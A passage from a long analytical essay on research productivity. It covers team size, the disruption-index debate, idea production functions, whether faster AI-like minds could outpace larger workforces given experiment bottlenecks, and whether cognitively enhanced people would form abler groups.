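Italy provides a partial check, because its universities could do little to compete for the best researchers. The state set salaries by rank and seniority, and most funding did not depend on performance. In *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012) compared the size of research staffs with their citations per person in 183 scientific fields. They set aside 59 fields in which the share of top or inactive researchers varied with size. In 106 of the other 124, they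 found no significant link between size and productivity, and none of the eight fields of physics showed one.

Their test was crude, since they only checked whether universities with above-median staffs also had above-median productivity. They found a link in 18 of 124 fields, and larger staffs were more productive in all 18. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 12 links, but about half of those should have favored smaller staffs. So size may help a little in some fields. The Italian results still suggest that part of the British pattern comes from where good researchers work, rather than from what a large department does for them.

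### Why larger laboratories publish less per person

*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) reports on 398 biology laboratories in Britain, each consisting of a leader and the students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff who work for that person. On average, a laboratory had about seven members and published 22 papers in five years.

The number of papers grew roughly as the 0.57th power of the number of people, so a laboratory twice as large published about 48 per cent more. Citations per paper rose by only about 9 per cent.

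This looks like process loss, but Cook and colleagues give a better explanation. A straight line fitted their data about as well as any curve they tried:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

An eleventh member thus adds as many papers as a second. Output per person falls as a laboratory grows because the leader accounts for about ten papers, and there is still only one leader. By this formula, 12 people would publish 31 papers in one laboratory and 39 in two laboratories of six, each with its own leader. The difference comes from the second leader rather than from less time spent on coordination.

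If so, an organization can keep growing by adding laboratories, as long as it can find people able to lead them. Cook and colleagues warn that hiring more leaders would probably lower their average quality. Some of the ten papers may also be due to a leader's network outside the laboratory, since the average paper had more than nine authors, many of whom probably worked elsewhere. The largest laboratory had only 31 people, so the relationship might not stay linear at larger sizes.

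Other studies disagree about the effects of size. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 studies, 42 of which reached either a single overall verdict or no clear one. Fifteen of those found that returns increased with size, nine that they diminished, seven that they were constant, and three that a medium size was best. The other eight were unclear. Some studies looked at individual researchers and others at whole universities, so they don't all address the same question. But they give little support to the idea that research generally becomes less productive once an institution grows beyond some fixed size.

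### Projects spread over several universities

Distance makes coordination harder. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) examined 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that coordinated more tended to produce more new knowledge and tools, and to train more students. The most useful coordination activities were dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators.

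Cummings and Kiesler found in related work that collaborations involving several universities did worse. According to an abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly. These findings are discouraging for a worldwide institution, which would have to rely on such collaborations unless it moved everyone to the same place.

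Struggling projects would not necessarily do better if they coordinated more. Members of a project that is going well have more to tell each other, so good results may cause some of the coordination. A project may also involve several universities because it is unusually ambitious, and such a project might have disappointed its funders even at a single university.

### How quickly researchers respond to a crisis

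Sudden events make it possible to measure how fast researchers publish, because everyone learns of them at about the same time. *Faster alone vs. further together* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,537,284 papers that mentioned one of 25 such events, including Hurricane Katrina, the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. It compares each paper's publication date with the date when most people became aware of the event.

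Single authors published about 100 days sooner than teams, but large teams were not much slower than small ones. Teams of two to four took 96 days longer than single authors, teams of five to nine took 12 days longer still, and the largest teams were slightly faster than those. If coordination caused the delay, we would expect it to keep growing with the team. A simpler explanation is that many solo papers were comments or essays, which one person can write in a week, while teams were more often collecting data. Team size was a weak predictor of speed. It ranked 11th of the 13 factors that Coles and colleagues considered, and the effectiveness of the government in the corresponding author's country ranked first.

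Papers by larger teams had more impact. Single-authored papers averaged 6 scholarly citations, those by two to four authors 15, and those by five to nine authors 25. News reports and policy documents also mentioned larger teams' papers more often. Impact rose with the logarithm of team size, so each doubling of the team added about the same amount, and going from 50 authors to 100 would add no more than going from five to ten.

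Larger teams have this advantage per paper, not per person. At the averages above, seven people who each published one paper alone would receive about 43 citations in total, compared with 25 for one paper by a team of five to nine. An organization that wanted the most citations might therefore have its members work alone, but seven minor papers would be a poor substitute if it needed one good answer.

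Coles and colleagues don't claim that adding authors improves a paper. They note that the most promising ideas may attract larger groups and large teams may have more influential friends rather than better ideas.

### The disruption index

Citation counts measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of it either by opening a new subject or by improving an old one. The distinction matters here because an organization that only refined existing ideas, however well, could not replace a superintelligence that came up with new ones.

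The *disruption index*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, is an attempt to separate the two kinds of work. It looks at whether later papers cite a paper together with its references, which are the earlier works that it cites. The formula is

disruption = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

where

- *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references;
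- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The idea is that a new paper has displaced its predecessors if researchers cite it without them, and has developed them if researchers cite both. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to +1, when every later paper cites only the new one. The papers counted in *R*, which cite the predecessors but not the new paper, pull the score towards zero.

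Suppose a new paper has one reference. Six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. The index is then (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4, so the new paper is moderately disruptive.

### The case for small teams

The best-known use of the index is a 2019 study in *Nature*. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, measured disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software.

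Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results. A small team's success often became the basis for a large team's later success.

The effect could arise because different people choose to work in small and large teams, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, taking account of their subject matter. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. They also examined how often papers combined ideas from distant fields. Such combinations became more common as teams grew to eight to ten people, then less common in larger teams. They suggest that people combine distant ideas more easily when a few members know both fields than when the knowledge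 is spread across a large team. This fits the argument that some insights require one person to know all the relevant ideas.

Even if all this is right, it would limit the size of teams rather than organizations. An institution with a million researchers could put most of them in groups of three and have larger groups develop what those groups found. However, small teams with grants from several major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. This might be because reviewers chose safe projects, or because researchers felt bound to follow the plans in their proposals. A large institution that approved projects the same way could lose the advantage of small teams even if it had many of them.

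### Whether reference lists explain the pattern

Huang and Xie (October 2026) think the small-team advantage is mostly an artifact of the index. They reproduced the original pattern in about 47 million papers but argue that it arises because larger teams cite more references.

Adding a reference can lower the index. Suppose the new paper in the earlier example also cites a popular handbook. Two of the six later papers that cited the new paper but none of its other references also cite the handbook, so *F* falls to 4 and *B* rises to 4. Another 30 papers cite the handbook but not the new paper, which raises *R* to 32. The index drops from 0.4 to zero, though the paper's contribution to science hasn't changed.

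In the real data, the average index fell by 0.0165 between the shortest reference lists and lists of about 30 references. When Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, so that no paper could really have displaced another, the index still fell by 0.0141, about 85 per cent as much. This is good evidence that the length of the list affects the score for purely arithmetical reasons.

It is less clear that the length of reference lists explains the difference between small and large teams. Bigger teams have longer lists only over part of the range of team sizes. In every period Huang and Xie examined, single authors cited more references on average than teams of two to five did. The explanation could still be right, because single authors also wrote a larger share of the papers with very short lists, where the index is highest.

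To remove the effect, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from team papers until their lists were about as short as those in single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher, reversing the pattern. This may overcorrect. A paper with only ten references probably cites its main predecessors, but deleting 20 of a paper's 30 references may remove the most important one. Later papers that cite both the paper and that predecessor would then be counted as citing only the paper, making it look more disruptive than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and they don't treat the result as proof of causation.

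They also propose a measure called the *one-reference disruption index*, which applies the same formula to a paper and each of its references separately, then averages the scores. The table shows how the two measures change when the paper in the example adds a second reference.

| References | *F* | *B* | *R* | Standard index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
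| The original one and the handbook | 4 | 4 | 32 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| The original one and an obscure paper that nobody else cites | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Adding the handbook lowers the new measure less than the old one. The handbook alone gives (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 30), or about 0.11, and averaging this with 0.40 gives 0.25.

Disruption, as measured by the one-reference index, increases with team size, from an average of 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie found this pattern in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

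They tested both measures on six lists of celebrated research, including Nobel-winning papers. In a random pair of one Nobel-winning paper and one ordinary paper, the Nobel-winning paper has the higher one-reference score 98 per cent of the time, but the higher standard score only 73 per cent of the time. On *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the standard score did worse than chance, ranking the celebrated paper above the ordinary one in only 26 per cent of pairs.

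### The reply

Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They argue that the new measure identifies important papers but can't distinguish the disruptive ones.

Their main example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. One group of physicists had just produced a condensate from rubidium atoms. A second group, whose work later earned a share of a Nobel Prize, then made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. The sodium paper was a major advance, but it extended the rubidium result rather than replacing it. Its score on the standard index is −0.55, which fits that description, but its score on the one-reference index is +0.61.

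This is because the one-reference index gives all references equal weight, so the minor ones outweigh the rubidium experiment that the sodium group was building on. Most researchers who cited the sodium paper also cited the rubidium paper, so the rubidium reference scores −0.59. Few of them cited two earlier papers on trapping atoms, which score +0.89 and +0.96.

This is a general problem with the measure. A paper's score against a reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers citing it also cite that reference. If a paper has 1,000 citations, any reference with fewer than 500 citations must give a positive score. Most reference lists contain a few famous papers and many obscure ones, which push the average towards +1. In the table, citing a paper that nobody else cited raised the one-reference index from 0.40 to 0.70 without changing the standard index.

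Lin and colleagues found the same problem in other prize-winning work. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the standard index, but all but one of these had positive scores on the new measure. They also showed that part of the new measure's success at identifying Nobel papers is unrelated to disruption. When they ignored the sign of the standard index, so that −0.55 counted as 0.55, its success rate in their sample rose from 78 to 89 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the one-reference index.

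The new one-reference index may partly measure fame, which seems a serious objection to it. Prize-winning papers have many citations, which makes it hard for them to get a negative score against an ordinary reference. Large teams also tend to get more citations, so fame could explain some of the index's rise with team size. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone doesn't pick out prize-winning papers, but that does not rule out an effect of citations.

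The reply's own evidence about team size is weaker. Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references, which is better than deleting references at random. Teams were more likely than single authors to be in the bottom 5 per cent of the standard index, especially teams of ten or more. This shows that teams are more likely to write strongly developmental papers, but not that they are less likely to write disruptive ones. If large teams do more consequential work of both kinds, they could be overrepresented at both extremes, as Nobel-winning papers are.

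### What could settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both find that larger teams score lower on the standard index without adjustment for other factors, and both accept that larger teams generally have longer reference lists. Both also find that the one-reference index identifies Nobel-winning papers better than the standard index does, but still tends to rise with the length of the reference list.

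Huang and Xie found that the standard index falls steeply as lists get longer, while Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend among 9.4 million journal articles. Both groups took their data from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, but selected different papers. If each group ran its analysis on the other's selection, they would probably learn within days why their results differ.

The next step would be to compare papers from the same field and year with similar numbers of references and citations, and to report the average and both extremes for each team size. According to Huang and Xie, Alexander Petersen and colleagues found in 2025 that the small-team advantage largely disappeared once they accounted for references and citations. If that holds up, team size may have little effect on disruption.

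None of this would show which index measures disruption better, and neither would prizes, because committees reward both disruptive work and work that extends earlier research. A better test would be to have specialists read a few thousand papers, without seeing the scores or the authors' names, and judge whether each one displaced earlier work or extended it. The better index would agree with their judgments more often. For now, the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that either small or large teams are more disruptive.

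### Why these patterns do not show cause and effect

The size of a research team depends partly on the problem it works on. Building a particle detector takes many people, while an essay rarely needs more than a few. If detectors mostly test existing theories while essays sometimes propose new ones, small teams will look more disruptive even if team size itself has no effect. Comparing papers by the same author doesn't fully solve this, because the same physicist may write essays alone and report experiments with fifty others. Controlling for the subject helps, but two papers on the same subject can still have very different aims.

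The number of authors is also a poor measure of labor. Five authors who each spend two months on a paper put in ten months in total, less than an eighth of the time that Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem. Some listed authors may have contributed only a sample or a signature, while a technician who worked on the paper for a year may not be listed. If large teams produce better papers, it could be because they put in more work per paper rather than because they work well together.

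Failed projects often leave no papers, so published work can be a misleading guide to whether people do better research alone or in teams. Suppose 100 people work alone for a year and 60 of them publish, with an average of 10 citations each. In another year, the same people form 20 teams of five, and 15 teams publish, with an average of 30 citations each. The average team paper has three times as many citations, but the individuals earned 600 citations in total and the teams only 450. The disruption index has a similar gap because it provides little information about papers that nobody cites, which are much more common among single authors.

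A funding agency could avoid most of these problems with a lottery. It could choose a few hundred projects that either three people or twelve could reasonably attempt, and randomly assign each one to a team of three or twelve, with the same total budget. Ten years later, assessors who didn't know the team sizes could judge what every project had achieved, including those that published nothing. The results would not apply to projects like ATLAS, which no team of three could attempt, but they would show whether the larger teams had better ideas or merely attracted more attention.

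## What a larger research workforce buys, and whether time can replace speed

Even if such a lottery showed that teams of three have better ideas than teams of twelve, a society could still expand its research by funding many more teams of three. The gain would then depend on the total number of researchers. A million researchers in well-chosen teams might discover a hundred times as much as ten thousand would, or they might mostly repeat each other's work.

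### The idea production function

Economists who study growth describe this with an *idea production function*:

d*A*/d*t* = *N*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from how productive the economy is, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount added each year. *N* is the number of researchers. The *parallelization exponent*, λ, determines how much extra researchers add (it is unrelated to the λ in Becker and Murphy's model). The other exponent, φ, determines how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the microscope did in biology. If φ is negative, discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, because people make the easy ones first.

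If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. λ could be lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas this year, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers try 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred try 63, and a thousand try practically all of them. Going from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, but going from a hundred to a thousand multiplies it by only 1.6. In this example, λ falls as the number of researchers grows.

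A single organization could avoid the duplication by giving each of the first hundred people a different idea. But it would then have nothing new for the next person to do, so crowding would remain a problem. New recruits may also be less able than existing researchers if the people best suited to research already do it.

### Estimates of λ

Economists don't agree on the value of λ, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses 1 in its main calculations and 0.75 as a check. They account for weaker recruits separately by dividing research spending by wages, so that someone who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. They also suggest that λ may be lower in the short run, because doubling research within a year would cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. They cite one economist who considered values above 1, on the grounds that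 researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found a much lower average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the labor that went into it, and lower in studies that used population or included only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. Because the estimates depend so much on the method, 0.2 is hard to treat as a measurement of one underlying quantity, but it suggests that 0.75 could be optimistic.

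The differences between these values are enormous for an organization that wants to grow:

| λ | Research input from 100 times as many people | Workforce needed for 100 times the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 10 billion times as large |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 times as large |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 464 times as large |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 times as large |

The supply of people is also limited. Roughly one person in a thousand worldwide works in research, so employing everyone alive as a researcher would multiply the workforce by about a thousand. That would multiply research input by about 180 if λ is 0.75, 32 if it is 0.5 and only four if it is 0.2.

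### Crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. One of their measures was how closely the rankings of a subject's 50 most-cited papers matched from one year to another. They found that in fields that publish many papers a year, the same papers tend to stay at the top. New papers in these fields seldom become highly cited, and those that do don't get there by gradually gathering attention.

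A likely reason is that researchers have limited time to read. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only one in 500 papers in a field that publishes 100,000. Researchers in the larger field might then rely on the papers everyone already knows, so a new idea would have trouble reaching enough people to catch on.

However, Chu and Evans concede that their analyses can't rule out another explanation. A young field may explore many directions, settle on a productive set of ideas and grow because of them. The field's age would then explain both its size and why its most-cited papers stay the same. Those papers may also stay the same because they are right, while progress continues in papers that never reach the top 50.

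If limited attention is the cause, a large organization could counter it by paying people to read new papers picked at random, or by dividing a field of 100,000 researchers into a hundred smaller ones. Smaller fields would be easier to follow, but researchers would find it harder to notice ideas that connect two of them.

### More minds or faster minds

Suppose existing researchers could think 100 times faster, instead of each being joined by 99 new colleagues. This would add no weaker recruits and no extra people to duplicate work, and each researcher could see the others' results before choosing what to do next. Research input would therefore be 100 times as large whatever the value of λ, as long as nothing else was scarce. Faster thinking would also shorten the serial part of the work, which under Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed it up.

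In most sciences, something other than thinking time is scarce. A four-year biology project might involve three years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. Minds that ran 100 times faster would finish the thinking in 11 days, but the cells would still take a year to grow, so the whole project would be only 3.9 times as fast.

A large organization and faster minds would both have to wait for cells to grow, and neither could finish a five-year drug trial in two years. But if the organization's budget grew with its staff, it could buy more incubators and run many experiments at once, while faster minds would use up the existing equipment's capacity almost immediately. Scarce equipment therefore reduces the advantage of speed over numbers.

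Benjamin Jones, the economist who introduced the burden of knowledge, models these limits in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as many interdependent tasks, so being very good at some of them helps only a little if the others remain slow. He cites estimates that, in a typical field, the inputs combine roughly like a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. He also reports that about two-thirds of research spending goes to labor.

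Jones uses the model to ask what better machines could do, but it applies equally to faster people. Suppose researchers became *k* times as fast at no extra cost, while equipment, materials and buildings stayed the same. With a harmonic mean, and a budget that shifts towards whatever is now scarce, progress would speed up by a factor of

1/(⅓ + ⅔/√*k*)<sup>2</sup>

For *k* = 100, this is 6.25, and even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only nine times as fast. The exact numbers depend on using the harmonic mean, and the study supporting it varied the people in teams rather than their equipment. Jones also stresses that fields differ. In pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, faster minds could speed up progress enormously, but in drug development or particle physics the gain might be modest.

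Better thinking can sometimes reduce the number of experiments needed. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a Forethought paper based on interviews with AI researchers, lists computing power for large experiments, data collection and the time experiments take as possible bottlenecks. But it also lists gains from designing experiments better and avoiding subtle bugs. A large human organization could get some of these gains by having more people check each experiment before running it.

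### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate how much faster minds would help when experiments stay scarce. They imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of time to use it:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
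| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading company that has expanded quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp is a version of NormalCorp with fewer, somewhat less able employees who are 50 times slower.

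Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if slowing researchers down reduces progress that much, speeding them up should increase it by a similar factor. He expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

People who doubt that faster researchers would help much need some reason why human speed is special. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. The aliens could also argue that faster researchers would hardly help because computing is the bottleneck, but they would seem wrong to us. An obvious reply is that the returns to speed must diminish at some point, and the thought experiment can't show that we haven't already reached it.

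The comparison also depends on assumptions about λ. Greenblatt and Lifland made NormalCorp's staff five times the size of SlowCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times the size of NormalCorp's, to allow for λ falling as companies grow. They note that this roughly amounts to assuming a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those values, each increase gives about a threefold gain. They chose these assumptions to make the two steps comparable, so the assumptions don't add to the evidence on λ.

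On those assumptions, the fiftyfold speed and the larger staff would multiply AutomatedCorp's research labor by about 160, before counting its greater ability. Greenblatt's best guess is a twentyfold speed-up, which implies that scarce computing removes at least seven-eighths of the advantage. NormalCorp could match one year of AutomatedCorp's progress in about 20 years if its chips kept running throughout.

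One of several objections from readers was that SlowCorp is unfairly handicapped, because AI companies have developed methods that suit the labor and computing they have. SlowCorp couldn't complete a normal training run, since these take longer than a week. If companies had always had huge numbers of chips and very little time, they would have developed other methods, and SlowCorp would do better. The drop from NormalCorp to SlowCorp would then be a poor guide to how much AutomatedCorp gains.

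Another objection was that total computing is the wrong thing to hold constant. Methods that work in small experiments sometimes fail in large ones, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to full scale. Faster researchers could plan these experiments better but not run more of them. The reply was that researchers could choose a smaller target scale and run many experiments close to it, though they would lose some of the benefits of size.

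A third reader thought that a thousand research groups working in parallel might have the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that managing them would become disproportionately harder. The reader expected a tenfold speed-up rather than a twentyfold one. But this objection applies mainly to adding workers. If λ were as low as 0.4, 50 times as many workers would still count as a fivefold gain, and the fiftyfold speed would lose nothing to duplication. The objection is more damaging to a human organization, which would have to rely on adding workers alone.

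A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's article pointed out that people eventually have to build a product and use it in the real world. It is fairly easy to say what makes a chess program better, but people may have to try a word processor or a screwdriver to know whether it has improved.

### Falling research productivity

A larger workforce may also find that research gets harder. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the effective number of researchers. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a steady annual rate.

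"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in almost every case it examined. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but economic growth has not increased. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. If one person in a thousand did research at the start, ten doublings would make everyone a researcher within 130 years.

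Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and for treatments for cancer and heart disease, though one of their two measures for cotton showed a slight improvement. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the companies in their sample.

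The blog Nintil suggests that chip research may have become less productive because companies got worse at it, rather than because ideas got harder to find. Counting only Intel makes the decline in productivity far steeper, about 350-fold. If Nintil is right, a better-run organization could avoid much of the decline. But Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the research spending in Bloom and colleagues' total in 1971, so its research budget was bound to grow much faster than the industry's. Their most conservative measure, which covers many firms and counts only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, still shows an eightfold decline.

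The choice of units matters more. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Their results show that a modern chip designer's ideas produce a smaller percentage gain than those of a designer in 1971, but don't show that the modern designer has fewer good ideas.

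Part of the decline could also come from crowding. When the number of researchers keeps rising, a low λ and a low φ both reduce output per researcher, so their effects are hard to tell apart. With λ at 0.75 instead of 1, research productivity in the whole economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13. Whether the cause is crowding or harder ideas matters for an organization with plenty of time, because it could avoid crowding by staying small and working longer but couldn't make hard ideas easier by waiting.

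If λ is 1, the figures for the whole US economy imply a φ of about −2.4. Each doubling of productivity then makes the next 1 per cent of growth roughly ten times as hard. For computer chips φ is about 0.8, and each doubling makes the next only about 15 per cent harder. Chip research still became 18 times as hard because the industry went through about 21 doublings.

### Whether patience can replace speed

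In the idea production function, time is a perfect substitute for speed if the workforce stays constant. Minds that run 100 times faster do as much research in one year as ordinary minds do in 100 years. Time is also a better substitute for speed than a larger workforce is. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 100 times larger does ten years' worth of the original workforce's research in one year. The original workforce would do ten times as much over a century, with the same total number of working years.

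Patience has a further advantage, in that progress never stops. Suppose knowledge initially grows at a rate *g*, and φ is below 1. With a constant workforce, after *t* years the stock of knowledge will have multiplied by

[1 + (1 − φ)*gt*]<sup>1/(1 − φ)</sup>

This has no upper limit. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but every level of knowledge eventually arrives. How long it takes depends heavily on φ. If knowledge starts out growing at 1 per cent a year:

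| φ | Years until knowledge doubles | Years until it is 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 432 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 |
| −2 | 233 | 33,300 |

The last row is closest to the estimates for the whole economy, and results that take 33,300 years are of very little use. Minds that ran 100 times faster would need 333 years if nothing else held them back. A workforce 100 times larger would need about 3,300 years if λ is 0.5, or about 1,050 if it is 0.75. Giving human researchers more time is therefore a good way to match a superintelligence within a few centuries if φ is 0.5, but it would take far too long if φ is −2.

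Substituting time for speed also requires a stable population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, asks what happens if the population shrinks, as it eventually would if women everywhere had fewer than about two children on average. In the figures he used, rich countries were already below that level, with 1.8 children per woman in the United States and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In his model everyone contributes to new ideas, so the research workforce shrinks at the same rate as the population.

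If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work by the present workforce (taking λ as 1). Each year of waiting adds less work than the last, and because the total is finite, knowledge never passes a ceiling. Charles Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, and calculates that incomes initially growing at 1 per cent a year would level off at around 60 to 90 per cent above their present level.

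If the population is shrinking, extra time can't replace speed. If φ is −2 and λ is 1, for example, ordinary minds would end up with about 1.6 times today's knowledge. A population that shrank at the same rate but thought 100 times faster would fit in 10,000 years' worth of work and reach about 6.7 times today's knowledge. The slower population would never discover the knowledge between those two levels, even though its members could have discovered all of it if there had been enough of them for long enough.

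This outcome isn't inevitable, because birth rates may recover, and Charles Jones finds that a society that acts early enough can return to lasting growth. A shrinking society could also move more of its people into research, which would delay the ceiling until it had no other workers left to move. A scaled organization that planned to last for centuries would have to give birth rates as much attention as its laboratories.

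### What the equation assumes

In the basic model, knowledge never disappears. Charles Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but even slow forgetting can cap what a constant workforce achieves. Suppose φ is 0, and each year researchers add knowledge equal to 1 per cent of today's stock but 0.2 per cent of that year's stock is forgotten. However long they work, the stock will never exceed five times today's, because at that size forgetting would cancel out discovery.

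The equation also represents knowledge as a single quantity, *A*, that grows smoothly. Small improvements to known methods and new theories both increase *A*, so enough small improvements can always make up for a lack of new theories. But real progress might get stuck if the next step depends on one person having an insight that nobody has.

Most importantly, the model assumes that human researchers could make every discovery given enough time, even if they are slow or few. The same equation would predict that a constant population of chimpanzees would eventually discover general relativity. Multiplying the number of chimpanzees by a smaller constant to reflect their lower ability would only make the predicted date later.

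Unlike chimpanzees, people can write down their ideas, build on each other's work and follow long arguments one step at a time. Those abilities may be enough to discover anything that any mind could, but economists can't confirm this by fitting the equation to past growth, because all of that growth came from discoveries that people were able to make.

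## Networks of enhanced people

If some discoveries are beyond people as they are now, adding more people or time would not produce them, but more capable people might. Even if some form of enhancement worked and an organization consisted of people far more capable than today's researchers, they would still have to share their work among many minds. Enhancement could reduce the effort this takes by making them better colleagues, linking their brains, or giving them better ways to discuss their work.

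### Needing fewer colleagues

More capable people can each learn more, so a project needs fewer of them. Suppose a project draws on 100 specialties. If each member masters one, it needs 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. If each masters four, 25 people are enough, and they form 300 pairs. Enhancement would help even more with insights that require one person to have all the relevant knowledge, because these become far more likely as each person learns more.

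Enhanced people would not necessarily work in smaller teams, though. In Becker and Murphy's model of specialization, greater knowledge raises the benefit of a larger team without raising its coordination cost. With the values in the earlier example (θ = ½ and β = 1), if greater knowledge doubled the benefit of a team of any size, the best team would be four times as large. Enhanced people would need fewer colleagues for today's projects, but they might take on projects too big for anyone today.

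### Whether able people make able groups

The estimate that members' IQ accounts for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups comes from *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016), which reports three studies with 312 people. In a statistical model that combined two of the studies, individual IQ accounted for all the differences in groups' underlying ability. Bates and Gupta also failed to confirm Anita Woolley's results on turn-taking and the number of women. *Want a smart team?* (2017), a blog post about the research, recommends staffing teams with smart people.

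These studies are small, since 312 people can form at most 156 groups. Other estimates are much lower. *High-performing teams* cites meta-analyses in which members' average intelligence correlated at 0.31 with group performance, which would explain about 10 per cent of the variance in performance.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that Woolley's groups did tasks such as planning a shopping trip and typing a text together, which are not typical tests of intelligence. Earlier research tends to find that members' intelligence matters on tasks with a single correct answer. If that is right, enhancement would improve a group of mathematicians more reliably than a committee that has to negotiate a budget.

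The same study also shows how two people's abilities combine. It tested 105 pairs of students on questions that have tempting wrong answers, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is five cents.) Students got 48 per cent right alone and 70 per cent right when they answered the same questions again with their partner.

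If two people each have an independent 48 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 73 per cent of the time. The pairs therefore did about as well as they would have by adopting the right answer whenever either partner had it. The 73 per cent benchmark is a little too high, because partners tend to fail on the same hard questions. The pairs also had the advantage of a second attempt.

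When a group's main task is to recognize a right answer that one of its members has found, making the members abler can help as much as adding many more people. Ten people who each have a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem have slightly less than a 10 per cent chance between them. If enhancement raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the ten would have a 65 per cent chance. Without enhancement, it would take about 105 people to do as well.

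### Intelligence and cooperation

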